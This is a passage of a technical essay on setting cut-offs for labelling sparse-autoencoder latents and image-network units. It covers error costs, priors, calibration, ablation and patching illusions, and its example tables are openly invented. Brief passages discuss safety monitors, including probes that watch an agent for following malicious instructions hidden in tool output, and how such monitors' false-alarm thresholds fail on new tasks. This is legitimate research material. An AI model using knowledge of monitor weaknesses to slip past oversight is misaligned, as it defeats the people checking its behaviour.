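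In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that new kinds of input move the directions a model uses away from those the autoencoder learned. To correct for this, they adjust the decoder and leave the encoder unchanged. The adjustment may improve reconstruction and interventions, but it can't raise A's IoU on unfamiliar contracts, because each latent stays active on exactly the same inputs.

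Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. For latent A, these could be company filings, leases and website terms, with a separate lower limit for each. If the claim is about contracts in general, the sources are themselves a sample, and the size of that sample is three, however many passages each source supplies.

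## Setting the cut-off from the costs of errors

Whether Latent A's IoU is above 0.5 depends on how the researcher allows for sampling error and the size of the search, but nothing so far justifies 0.5 itself. One way to justify a cut-off is to treat reporting a match as a decision that can go wrong in two ways. The researcher can report a false match or fail to report a real one.

Let p be the probability that the match is real, F the cost of a false claim and M the cost of a miss. The expected cost of announcing is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of keeping quiet is p × M. Announcing is cheaper when

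p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false claim is four times as bad as a miss, p has to exceed 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If a miss is four times as bad as a false claim, p only has to exceed 0.2. *Credibility of genetic predictors for antiepileptic drug resistance* (Giacon, Cargnin and Terrazzino, 2025) used the second ratio to reassess published links between genes and drug resistance. It counted a link as noteworthy if the probability that the link was false was below 0.8. The activation threshold derived earlier also depended on how bad each error is, but it applies to a single passage, whereas the threshold for p applies to the label.

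### The chance that a match is real

A p-value doesn't give p, because p also depends on how common real matches are. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, give the calculation:

odds that a passing match is real = prior odds × (power ÷ significance level)

Suppose one pair in 1,000 is a real match, so the prior odds (the odds before the test) are 1 to 999. Suppose also that the test has 80% power at the 0.01 level, meaning that 80% of real matches pass it. Among 100,000 pairs, 80 of the 100 real matches pass, but so do 999 of the 99,900 others, so only about 7% of the passing matches are real. For 80% of them to be real, no more than 20 false matches can pass alongside the 80 real ones, which requires a level of 20 ÷ 99,900, or about 0.0002.

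A stricter level also causes more misses. Machete (2026) says in *Statistical Significance Revisited* that advocates of stricter levels have not quantified this drawback. For a one-sided test with a normally distributed score, moving from 0.01 to 0.0002 on the same data would cut the power from 80% to about 35%. Only 64% of the passing matches would then be real. Keeping the power at 80% would take about 1.9 times as much data.

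The 0.8 is also an average over all passing matches, and those that barely pass are less likely to be real. Bayarri and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, an individual result with a p-value of P multiplies the odds that the match is real by at most 1 ÷ (−e × P × ln P). For P = 0.0002 this is 216, so a match with exactly that p-value has at most an 18% chance of being real if the prior is 1 in 1,000. The p-value would have to be about 8 in a million for this upper limit to reach 0.8.

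Genetics made this change after many early findings failed to replicate. Bayarri and colleagues describe how the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium assumed in 2007 that one candidate association in 100,000 was real and that its tests had 50% power. It wanted ten real findings for each false one, which requires a significance level of 5 in 10 million. Virtually all of the 21 associations it reported have since replicated. If each concept has one matching latent among 16,384, the same calculation with 80% power and four real findings for each false one gives a significance level of 12 in a million, about four times the Bonferroni level.

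Researchers can sometimes estimate the prior from the search results. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* estimated it from the share of genetic variants that passed a very strict test. With a target of 10% false discoveries, the measured false discovery rate was 1.7% for height, which had hundreds of discoveries, but 23% for LDL cholesterol, which had 22. The method is therefore least reliable when real matches are scarce. A low prior seems reasonable for autoencoder latents, because three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered almost none of the known features in one set of artificial data.

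### Three uses with different costs

The same latent can be good enough for one use and not for another. The cost ratios here are invented:

| Use | If the label is wrong | If a real match is missing | False claim : miss | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing candidates for study | Someone wastes an hour reading passages | A discovery may be lost | 1 : 4 | 0.2 |
| Publishing a catalogue | Other researchers build on the error | Someone can add it later | 4 : 1 | 0.8 |
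| Relying on the component in a safety monitor or audit | Harmful behaviour goes unnoticed while the team believes it is covered | The team uses another method | 99 : 1 | 0.99 |

The last ratio applies only if another method exists. If the component is the only sign of some dangerous behaviour, a miss is also very harmful and the cut-off should be lower. Errors also do more harm when they affect more people. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) includes one clinical-trial method that sets the cost of each error per person in the target population. Errors in a label that thousands of people rely on should be weighted in a similar way.

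*Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. Evidence that a latent helped generate hypotheses is therefore a poor reason to use it in a monitor.

No significance level can guarantee a 0.99 probability that a label is correct. A strict level makes a coincidental match unlikely, but it doesn't prevent mistakes like labelling a latent "contract language" when it responds to numbered clauses. If one in ten statistically significant matches has a mistake like this, the probability that a label is correct can't exceed 0.9, however small the p-value. To find out how common such mistakes are, researchers need components whose concept they already know.

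### Calibrating on components whose concept is known

The output neurons of an image classifier are the easiest example of components with a known concept, because training assigns each one a class. Researchers can also plant a concept in a model by training it on data they designed, or use a fully synthetic model. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 known features, of which 10,880 belong to hierarchies, so a latent can match a feature that is too broad or too narrow.

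The researcher scores every component against every concept and marks each pair as right or wrong. An ROC curve then plots the share of right pairs that score above each cut-off against the share of wrong pairs that do. The slope of the curve at any score is the likelihood ratio. As with the activation threshold, the best cut-off is the score where this ratio equals the number of wrong pairs per right pair, multiplied by F ÷ M.

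An invented calibration with 1,000 output neurons and 1,000 classes gives 1,000 right pairs and 999,000 wrong ones:

| IoU | Right pairs | Wrong pairs | Likelihood ratio | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 60 | 998,000 | 0.06 | 0.006% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 140 | 900 | 155 | 13% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 300 | 90 | 3,330 | 77% |
| Above 0.6 | 500 | 10 | 49,950 | 98% |

With these numbers, the cut-off would be 0.4 for a list of candidates and 0.6 for a catalogue, and no band would be good enough for a monitor. Latent A, with an IoU of 0.57, would have a 77% chance of being a real match if the calibration applied to it. That is far less certain than its tiny p-value suggests, because most high-scoring wrong pairs involve related concepts, such as a neuron for one breed of dog paired with another breed.

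The researcher then has to check the cut-off on components that were not used to set it. In their known-concept test, Oikarinen and colleagues tuned each score's settings on 5% of the neurons and reported results on the other 95%. In a more thorough example from genetics, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) calibrated 13 tools that predict whether a genetic variant causes disease (*Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*). They set the cut-offs on 11,834 variants with known classifications and tested them on 9,114 that entered the database later. They also removed any variants they could identify as part of the tools' training data.

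Pejaver and colleagues estimated that 4.41% of the variants in their reference set cause disease, while earlier work had assumed 10%. With the lower prior, the likelihood ratio needed for a 90% probability that a variant causes disease rises from 81 to 195, so overestimating the prior can make a cut-off much too lenient.

Certifying a very low error rate requires many known cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a minimum of 59 independent negative cases for certifying a false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence. By the same formula, a rate of 0.0002 requires about 15,000. The example has 999,000 wrong pairs, but they aren't independent, because each neuron appears in 999 of them.

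Gao handles repeated measurements by keeping only the highest score from each independent case. A researcher could likewise keep only the highest score that any wrong concept gets for each neuron. With 1,000 neurons and a cut-off equal to the highest of these scores, the researcher could certify that at most 0.3% of similar neurons have any wrong concept scoring above the cut-off.

### Whether the cut-off transfers

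The weak point is the assumption that hidden components are similar to output neurons. Training doesn't push hidden components towards a concept on the researcher's list, so their real matches may have lower scores. Suppose only 10% of real matches in a hidden layer had an IoU between 0.4 and 0.6, instead of 30%. The likelihood ratio for that band would fall to 1,110, and A's chance of being a real match would drop from 77% to 53%. Many hidden components may also have no right concept on the list, which would lower the prior.

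Synthetic models have the advantage that researchers can train an autoencoder on them and calibrate on its latents. *SynthSAEBench* puts its features into 768 dimensions and estimates that they are as crowded there as a billion features would be in Gemma-2-2B. But random feature directions can't reproduce every way that concepts can be confused in real text. The benchmark also assigns each latent to its best-matching feature even if the match is poor, so researchers still have to decide which matches count as right.

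Even a change of tasks can invalidate a threshold. Gao calibrated probes that monitor a language-model agent for signs that it will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7–20.0% on new tasks. A rate as high as the main activation probe's would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so the calibration tasks probably weren't representative.

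Researchers can recalibrate part of the false-match rate in the hidden layer itself by using shuffled documents or randomised networks. These provide pairs that are certainly wrong, but they leave out confusions between related concepts. The distribution of scores for real matches is harder to replace, and using the one from output neurons will probably make the cut-off too lenient.

Calibrating each layer or type of component separately might help. In genetics, *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* compares thresholds pooled across the genome with thresholds for single genes, and notes that switching to single-gene thresholds can change a variant's final classification.

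An easy additional check is to count the positive verdicts a cut-off produces. Some people had complained that Pejaver and colleagues' cut-offs would label too many variants as strong evidence of disease. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* applied the cut-offs to the genomes of 300 people and found a median of one such variant per person. For latents, the equivalent would be to count the matches that a cut-off produces on a randomised network. A large number would be a strong reason not to use the cut-off.

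### An "undecided" verdict

When the evidence is borderline, a researcher can say so and run another test. Suppose the test costs C and settles the question. The researcher should announce the match if p > 1 − C ÷ F, drop it if p < C ÷ M, and run the test otherwise. With F = 4, M = 1 and C = 0.2, this means announcing above 0.95 and dropping below 0.2. Latent A, at 77%, falls between these two cut-offs, and the obvious next step is to test it on contracts without numbered clauses. If the test cost 0.8 or more, the range between the cut-offs would disappear and the original cut-off of 0.8 would apply.

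Safety monitors already work this way for individual prompts. Kramár and colleagues trusted their probe when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest to a larger language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the larger model alone, though the uncertainty was large. Pejaver and colleagues likewise use an "indeterminate" band, in which a tool's score adds no evidence either way.

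The main objection to an undecided verdict is that undecided cases pile up. Variants of uncertain significance are accumulating quickly in genetic databases, and Pejaver and colleagues call their classification a major challenge. An undecided verdict can also hide a failure. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 independent negative cases, too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao warns against treating the zero false alarms as a success. Anyone who uses this verdict should therefore report how many components received it and what evidence would settle those cases.

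### Publishing graded scores

A more radical option is to publish the scores and let readers judge. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) is a prominent statement of this view in statistics. According to Machete, it proposes reporting p-values without a threshold and weighing them alongside prior evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, and real-world costs and benefits. For latents, this would avoid counting an IoU of 0.51 as a discovery while dismissing one of 0.49.

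Machete replies that abandoning thresholds leaves decisions to confidence intervals and ad hoc methods. A safety team has to decide whether to use a latent, so if the researcher doesn't set a cut-off, the team will need to set its own. Even a list of graded pairs sorted by score needs a cut-off, because nobody can read 8 million of them.

But these arguments support a cut-off at the point of decision, and a researcher who publishes a catalogue often doesn't know what decisions its readers face. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) cites a suggestion that people other than researchers may be better placed to judge the costs. Its title also points to the compromise of testing at several levels. A catalogue could publish each match's score and likelihood ratio and mark which of the three uses the match qualifies for. Readers with a different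 prior could then recalculate the probability, since the likelihood ratio doesn't include the prior.

### When the prior and the costs are guesses

Machete objects that the prior is "impossible to compute in practical situations", and how bad each error would be is often just as uncertain. This is a serious problem for anyone who reports a single probability such as 77%. But a conventional level also implies a trade-off between false claims and misses, so the objection isn't a good argument for using one. *Optimal alpha reduces error rates in gene expression studies* points out that someone who cared only about false claims would set the level to zero and never announce anything. In the earlier example, using the 0.01 level and announcing every match that passes makes sense only if a miss is at least 12.5 times as bad as a false claim. For the same reason, *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*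 (2018) calls particle physics' "five sigma" standard "without foundation" as a universal rule.

The practical response is to vary the guesses and see whether the decision changes. For latent A, with the likelihood ratio of 3,330 from the invented calibration:

| Share of pairs that are real | Chance that A's match is real | List as a candidate (0.2) | Publish in a catalogue (0.8) | Rely on in a monitor (0.99) |
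|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 97% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77% | Yes | No | No |
| 1 in 16,384 | 17% | No | No | No |

The decision not to rely on A in a monitor holds for all three priors, but the catalogue decision depends on the prior. A qualifies for the catalogue if at least about one pair in 830 is real, a claim that a reader can judge more easily than a bare probability. Similarly, at a prior of 1 in 1,000, A qualifies if a false claim is less than 3.3 times as bad as a miss.

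Giacon and colleagues did a simple version of this with priors of 0.05 and 0.001. Of seven genetic variants they considered possible influences on drug response, only one remained noteworthy at the lower prior, and only in one group of patients. They still rated the evidence for it as weak because of possible publication bias, which varying the prior can't correct.

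## Testing whether the model uses the concept

Even a 99% chance that latent A matches contract language would not show that the model uses A. Later layers might ignore A and get the same information from other activations. To find out, a researcher has to change A and see what happens to the output. There are three common ways to do this:

- Ablation removes a component's activity, usually by setting it to zero or to its average.
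- Steering adds a multiple of the component's direction to the activations.
- Patching copies a component's value from one run of the model into another.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses landmarks to explain patching. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves a component's activation, and inserts it while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

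### Why activations alone don't settle it

Suppose two numbers in a layer are equal on every passage, and the output copies the second. A probe that reads the first number predicts the output perfectly on these passages. If we raise only the first number by 1, the probe's prediction rises by 1 but the output doesn't change. More ordinary text can't reveal this, because the data would be the same if the output copied the first number.

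Guo and colleagues use this example in their October 2026 study, and their general proof works in a similar way. For any edit that moves the activations in a direction in which the recorded ones never differ, there could be another model that gives the same output on every recorded input but responds differently to the edit. Correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients would be identical for the two models, so they can't determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect.

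The proof doesn't cover edits that combine differences already present in the data. Guo and colleagues evaluated prompts in groups of at most 11, whose differences span at most 10 dimensions, so nearly all of a typical steering edit fell outside those dimensions. With enough varied text, the differences might span the whole layer, and the proof would no longer apply. Even then, if two activations were almost always equal, it would be hard to tell which one mattered.

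Gradients measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each activation, and anyone with access to the model's weights can compute them. Guo and colleagues multiply the planned edit to the activations by the gradient and average over prompts. The result, which they call the attribution, estimates the edit's effect on the output.

They compared attributions with probe coefficients in four pairs of a language model and an autoencoder, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. The output was the log-probability of the right answer:

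| Model | Probe coefficient ÷ attribution (median) | Probe coefficient ÷ measured steering effect (median) | Ablations with correctly predicted sign: gradient / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 22 | 132 | 92% / 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 31 | 272 | 91% / 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 400 | 93% / 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 298 | 97% / 35% |

The two ratios come from different sets of latents. The steering ratio is larger partly because Guo and colleagues chose the steering latents for their high probe coefficients.

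The probes' sign predictions also scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because of how the study scored them. Each probe read only the final token, so it predicted no change when the latent was inactive there, and the study counted that as a wrong sign. When Guo and colleagues averaged over all tokens, this problem nearly disappeared. The probes still disagreed in sign with the attribution for 34–54% of latents in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, which is close to guessing, and for about 16% in Llama. The study is good evidence that these probes predict the effects of edits badly, but the gap between 91–97% and 17–35% overstates their inaccuracy.

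Gradients are reliable only for fairly small edits. When the researchers steered by five times a latent's highest observed activation, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half for most latents.

### The "Turkish" example

Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues set two latents to zero, one at a time. Both came from a list of 39 that a statistical test of importance had selected for questions about languages:

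| Latent | Rank in the list | Size of the edit | Probability of "Turkish" afterwards | Change predicted by the gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102779 | 1 | 97.0 | 0.353 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 99439 | 23 | 24.2 | 0.403 | 0.224 | 0.201 |

The last two columns show changes in log-probability, in standard deviations. Relative to the size of the edit, the 23rd-ranked latent had more than 50 times the effect of the first-ranked one. But removing it made the right answer more likely, so the result would count against a claim that this latent helps the model answer "Turkish", however large the effect.

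The example illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how common it is. Guo and colleagues chose it after the fact. Their rule required a case where selecting latents by attribution had worked better, and only one combination of model and task qualified.

Another prompt from the same task shows why researchers still have to run the edit. For a question about Italy, simultaneously removing the ten latents with the highest attribution-based scores lowered the probability of "Italian", although their summed gradients predicted a rise.

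Studies of steering have found a similar difference between what activates a latent and what it does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each latent an input score for how well it captures patterns in the text, and an output score for whether it has an understandable effect on what the model writes. Latents rarely scored high on both. Dropping latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) got even better results by selecting latents for their effect on the model's confidence in its next token.

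Filtering by output score doesn't always help, though. *From Input to Output* (2026) selected latents using evidence about both their inputs and their effects. This selection did 30.5% better than the output-score filter and 23.2% better than no filter, which implies that the output-score filter was slightly worse than no filter.

### What a causal criterion should contain

A claim that the model uses A for contract language needs its own cut-off, separate from the one for IoU. It should have five parts:

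1. A prediction, made in advance, of what the edit will change and in which direction.
2. A minimum size for the effect.
3. A larger effect than random directions produce when the edit has the same magnitude.
4. A limit on changes to anything else.
5. An edit that preserves the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

The last part is easy to overlook. An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, so replacing them with an edited reconstruction also removes whatever the autoencoder missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the alternative:

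h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the original activation vector, z and z′ are the latents before and after the edit, and D is the decoder. This changes only the edited latent's contribution.

Suppose a researcher predicts that setting A to zero will raise the model's loss on contract terms, such as "hereinafter", by at least 0.05. The results, which are invented, could look like this:

| Edit | Rise in loss on contract terms | Rise in loss on other words in the same passages |
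|---|---|---|
| Use the reconstruction, with A unchanged | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Use the reconstruction, with A at zero | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Set A to zero and keep the reconstruction error | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Random direction of equal magnitude, error kept (95th percentile) | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The effect of A is 0.12, which passes. Discarding the reconstruction error would have given 0.22 for A, and 0.10 even for a latent that does nothing.

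Off-target effects are best measured on text where A is active. A is inactive on 98,600 of the 99,000 passages without contract language, so ablating it can't affect them. Averaging over all 99,000 would make almost any side effect look negligible. Steering can change every passage, so its side effects need to be measured on ordinary text too.

Random directions are a fairly weak control, since many of them may have little effect on anything. A stronger control is to ablate other latents that are about as active on the same passages. The researcher should also choose the replacement value in advance, because it can change the result. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* that setting units to their average activation did more damage to the image networks they studied than setting them to zero.

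### How redundancy hides a component that matters

A model can use a component and still perform well without it. Suppose a later layer recognises a contract when either A or B is active. B is active on 950 of the 1,000 contract passages, so removing A changes the result on at most 50 of them. Removing both would affect at least 950. Ablating A alone would make it look unimportant, although the later layer uses it as an input on every passage.

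Some parts of a model become active only after a component is ablated, and they can then perform its function. An ablation that doesn't change the model's behavior is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the component. Ablating a group of components that carry the same information is a better test, but it supports a claim about the group, not about any single component in it.

### How an edit can create its own path

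Makelov and colleagues show the opposite error with a network small enough to work through by hand. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so the output always equals the third number, x.

If we give the network an input of 1 and patch in the value from an input of 5, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, the hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as it would be for an input of 5, although the direction leaves out the only number that normally matters. This happens because the first number differs between the inputs, and the patch uses that difference to change the second number, which the network never otherwise uses.

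They found a similar case in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary", and the patches came from sentences with the first two names swapped. The researchers searched for the direction whose patch most reduced the model's preference for the right name. They then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore:

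| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The best direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream (the running total that carries information between layers) kept most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP layer also slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, which is hard to explain if the layer normally carries the signal.

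In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They also argue that the third number in the small network, which everyone agrees is the real path, would fail the check. When they remove the ignored part of that number's direction, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5.

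That objection fails because it leaves the remaining direction at a reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescaled that direction to length one, and the patch then gives 5. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues say it would strengthen their case. The check can't detect the false path in this network either, since only one direction affects the output and both patches reduce to patching that direction. The small network shows that the problem can occur, but it can't be used to test the check.

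Their point about GPT-2 is stronger. The model gets 91.6% of answers right, and the MLP direction changed at most 4.2% of them, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that models often spread a signal over several components, so one that consistently removes almost half the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Fixing a minimum effect in advance would have settled whether a 46.7% reduction counts, but showing whether the model normally uses the path requires the other rows of the table.

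### Selective units and important units

Researchers working on image networks met this problem before sparse autoencoders were common. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. If activity counts as 1 and inactivity as 0, latent A scores 0.99 for contract language and B scores 0.92, so this index barely registers B's low precision.

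Morcos and colleagues then ablated the units one at a time. In a network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage its removal caused (0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, removing more selective units tended to cause less damage (−0.428), mainly because of the early layers. They caution that they tested selectivity for classes, and that the result may not extend to features such as edges or textures.

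Later studies disagreed (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020, *Selectivity Considered Harmful*). One confirmed the result for single units but found that selectivity seemed useful when many units were ablated together, which suggests redundancy. Another found that removing a selective unit reduces accuracy on particular classes, though not always the one the unit responds to most, and raises accuracy on others. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a unit's importance. With 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit that lowered accuracy on one breed of dog by 50 percentage points would lower overall accuracy by only 0.05 points. Studies that tested selectivity for edge orientation or linguistic features found that the selective units were more important.

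Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to be more or less selective instead of ablating units. They reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 in one network without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. In another, lower selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Training for higher selectivity made every network worse. This is strong evidence that image networks don't need selective units. But an ordinary network may still use the ones it has, since a network trained without them may learn a different solution.

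### What philosophical criteria would add

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests. The first criterion, information, is met if a probe can predict a property from a layer's activations on new inputs with an average loss below some threshold. Harding doesn't set the threshold, which has to depend on the base rate. For a concept in 1% of passages, a probe that always predicts a probability of 1% has an average loss of only 0.081 bits. A probe that uses only whether A is active lowers this to about 0.032 bits.

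The second criterion is that the model uses the information about the property. To show this, an edit has to reduce that information, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and make the model worse at a stated task. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read the information, so Harding requires the edit to make every plausible probe less certain about the property. For a claim about the whole layer, this requirement would help when the information is redundant, because ablating A wouldn't be enough if a probe could still recognise contracts from B.

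The third is misrepresentation, which occurs when an activation leads the rest of the model to treat an input as having a property it lacks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that has to judge whether two things are the same. If its internal state for "same" occurs when they differ, that can explain a wrong answer.

A's 400 false alarms provide a way to test this. If the model predicts contract terms in those passages, and assigns them lower probability after A is set to zero, the false alarms are probably the model's own mistakes. If A has some other effect there, "contract language" is probably the wrong label. *Representation in large language models* objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the claims less general. That loss of generality seems acceptable for a threshold, because an ablation can only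 measure an effect on some task.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require a model's internal representation of truth to meet four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information criterion. They consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant, because anything that represents truth can mark a false sentence as true. Coherence means that rewording a sentence doesn't change the result and negating it reverses the result. Uniformity means that the same readout works across subjects.

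These requirements respond to a real failure. Some probes for truth were more than 80% accurate on a dataset of common facts that contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, accuracy fell to 40–60%. The two requirements that Harding lacks were designed for beliefs, but they have reasonable equivalents for concepts:

| Requirement | What it would add to a threshold for latent A |
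|---|---|
| Information or accuracy | A minimum score on new passages, set relative to the base rate |
| Use | A minimum effect on a named task, with other information left intact |
| Misrepresentation | Evidence that A's false alarms make the model treat other text as contracts |
| Coherence | A limit on how often A changes when a contract is reworded |
| Uniformity | A minimum score for each kind of contract, such as leases and company filings |

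Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four of their requirements as matters of degree, so the researcher still has to choose the thresholds. When the concept is truth, use is the hardest requirement to test, because accurate beliefs help a model both to inform and to deceive. Use is easier to test for contract language, since the researcher can at least predict which words should become less likely when component A is removed.

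## Cut-offs in tools for image networks

Most tools that label units in image networks measure when a unit is active but don't test whether the network uses that unit. The table compares five of them, two of which are introduced here. INVERT searches for the concept, or combination of concepts, that a unit best separates from everything else. Concept induction draws labels from a large hierarchy of concepts and tests them on pictures from a web search.

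| Tool | Score | Cut-off | Reason given | Main error left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | IoU over pixels | 0.04 | Other cut-offs rank networks the same way | False alarms, especially for rare concepts |
| CLIP-Dissect | Similarity between a word and a neuron's top images | 0.16 | Human ratings above it average 0.75 | Misses, and false alarms outside the top images |
| INVERT | AUC | p < 0.05 | Guards against chance matches | Inflation from the search, and low precision |
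| TCAV | Share of a class's images on which the concept raises the class's output | t-test with a correction | Guards against arbitrary directions | Effects too small to matter |
| Concept induction | Hit rate | 80% | An earlier study used it | False alarms |

### Network Dissection

A convolutional unit produces a grid of activations for each image, one per location. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set a threshold for each unit that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, enlarge each grid to the size of its image, and mark the pixels above the threshold. They compute the IoU between the marked pixels and the pixels labelled with each of 1,197 concepts in Broden. The unit gets the label with the highest IoU and counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

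"Network Dissection" defends its cut-off of 0.04 by reporting that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This is a good reason in a study that compares networks, as this one does, but it doesn't support the claim that a particular unit detects dogs.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, also explains the choice of 0.5%. The team tried quantiles from 0.25% to 4%. Smaller quantiles found fewer objects, and larger ones gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but both matched "brown" at larger quantiles. They kept 0.5% because they wanted specific labels.

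Part of this shift is arithmetic. If a concept covers a share π of the pixels, and π is at least 0.5%, the overlap can't exceed 0.005 and the union can't be smaller than π, so

IoU ≤ 0.005 ÷ π

When only the top 0.5% of activations count, a concept that covers 12.5% or more of the pixels can never pass the IoU cut-off of 0.04. Counting the top 4% instead raises the maximum IoU from 0.025 to 0.2 for a colour that covers 20% of the pixels, but lowers it from 1 to 0.125 for a concept that covers 0.5%. Counting a larger share of activations would therefore favour common concepts even if nothing else changed.

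The same cut-off also implies very different levels of precision:

| Share of pixels with the concept | Highest possible IoU | Precision at an IoU of 0.04 | Hit rate at an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.025 | Can't pass | Can't pass |

If a concept covers 0.5% of the pixels, its "detector" can be wrong on 92% of the pixels it marks. Some of this error comes from imprecise outlines, because the enlarged grid is coarse and, as Zhou and colleagues note, can be misaligned by a few pixels. A unit can mark many wrong pixels and still pick out the images that contain the concept.

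These figures apply when every image is scored, but Bau and colleagues score a concept only on images with at least one label of the same category, such as texture or colour, because Broden combines datasets with different kinds of labels. This doesn't affect colours, since every pixel has one of eleven colour names. The average colour covers 9% of the pixels, so its IoU can't exceed 0.055. Texture labels appear on roughly a tenth of the images. A unit active only on those images would be active on about 5% of the scored pixels, so no texture would be too common to pass. As a share of all pixels in the dataset, however, the limit is still 12.5%, because every pixel with the concept is in a scored image.

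The restriction matters more for false alarms. Suppose the dataset has 140 images of stripes, the average number per texture, and a unit is active on a fifth of their pixels and on no images of other textures. Its IoU is 0.20. But if all images are the same size, the striped images contain only 9% of its activity. The rest is on images without texture labels, where nobody recorded whether there were stripes. If there were none, the IoU over the whole dataset would be 0.07. Excluding these images is reasonable, because a missing label doesn't mean the concept is missing, but it leaves most of this unit's activity unchecked.

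Bau and colleagues compared the 256 units of one layer with random directions by rotating the layer at random, which keeps all its information. They found 80% fewer distinct concepts after the rotation, which is good evidence that the units are special directions. But the random directions still produced a fifth as many concepts as the units, so passing the cut-off is weak evidence about any single unit.

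Crowd workers also judged whether each label described most of a unit's 15 top image patches. Among units that people could interpret, the workers accepted 71% of the tool's labels and 91% of labels written by people in the last convolutional layer. In the first convolutional layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. These ratings can't measure misses or false alarms at lower activations.

### CLIP-Dissect and the cut-off of 0.16

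*CLIP-Dissect* needs no labelled images. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to find which of 20,000 common English words best fits the images that most activate a neuron. Only the top 100 images affect the match, and the score also depends on how well the word fits other neurons in the layer.

The cut-off comes from a small rating study. Two evaluators looked at the top ten images for each of 500 neurons and judged whether the neuron's description matched them, scoring 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. The average score was 0.655. The researchers then set the cut-off at a similarity of 0.16, the lowest value for which the neurons above it averaged at least 0.75. By this standard, 70% of the neurons in one network and 78% in another were interpretable.

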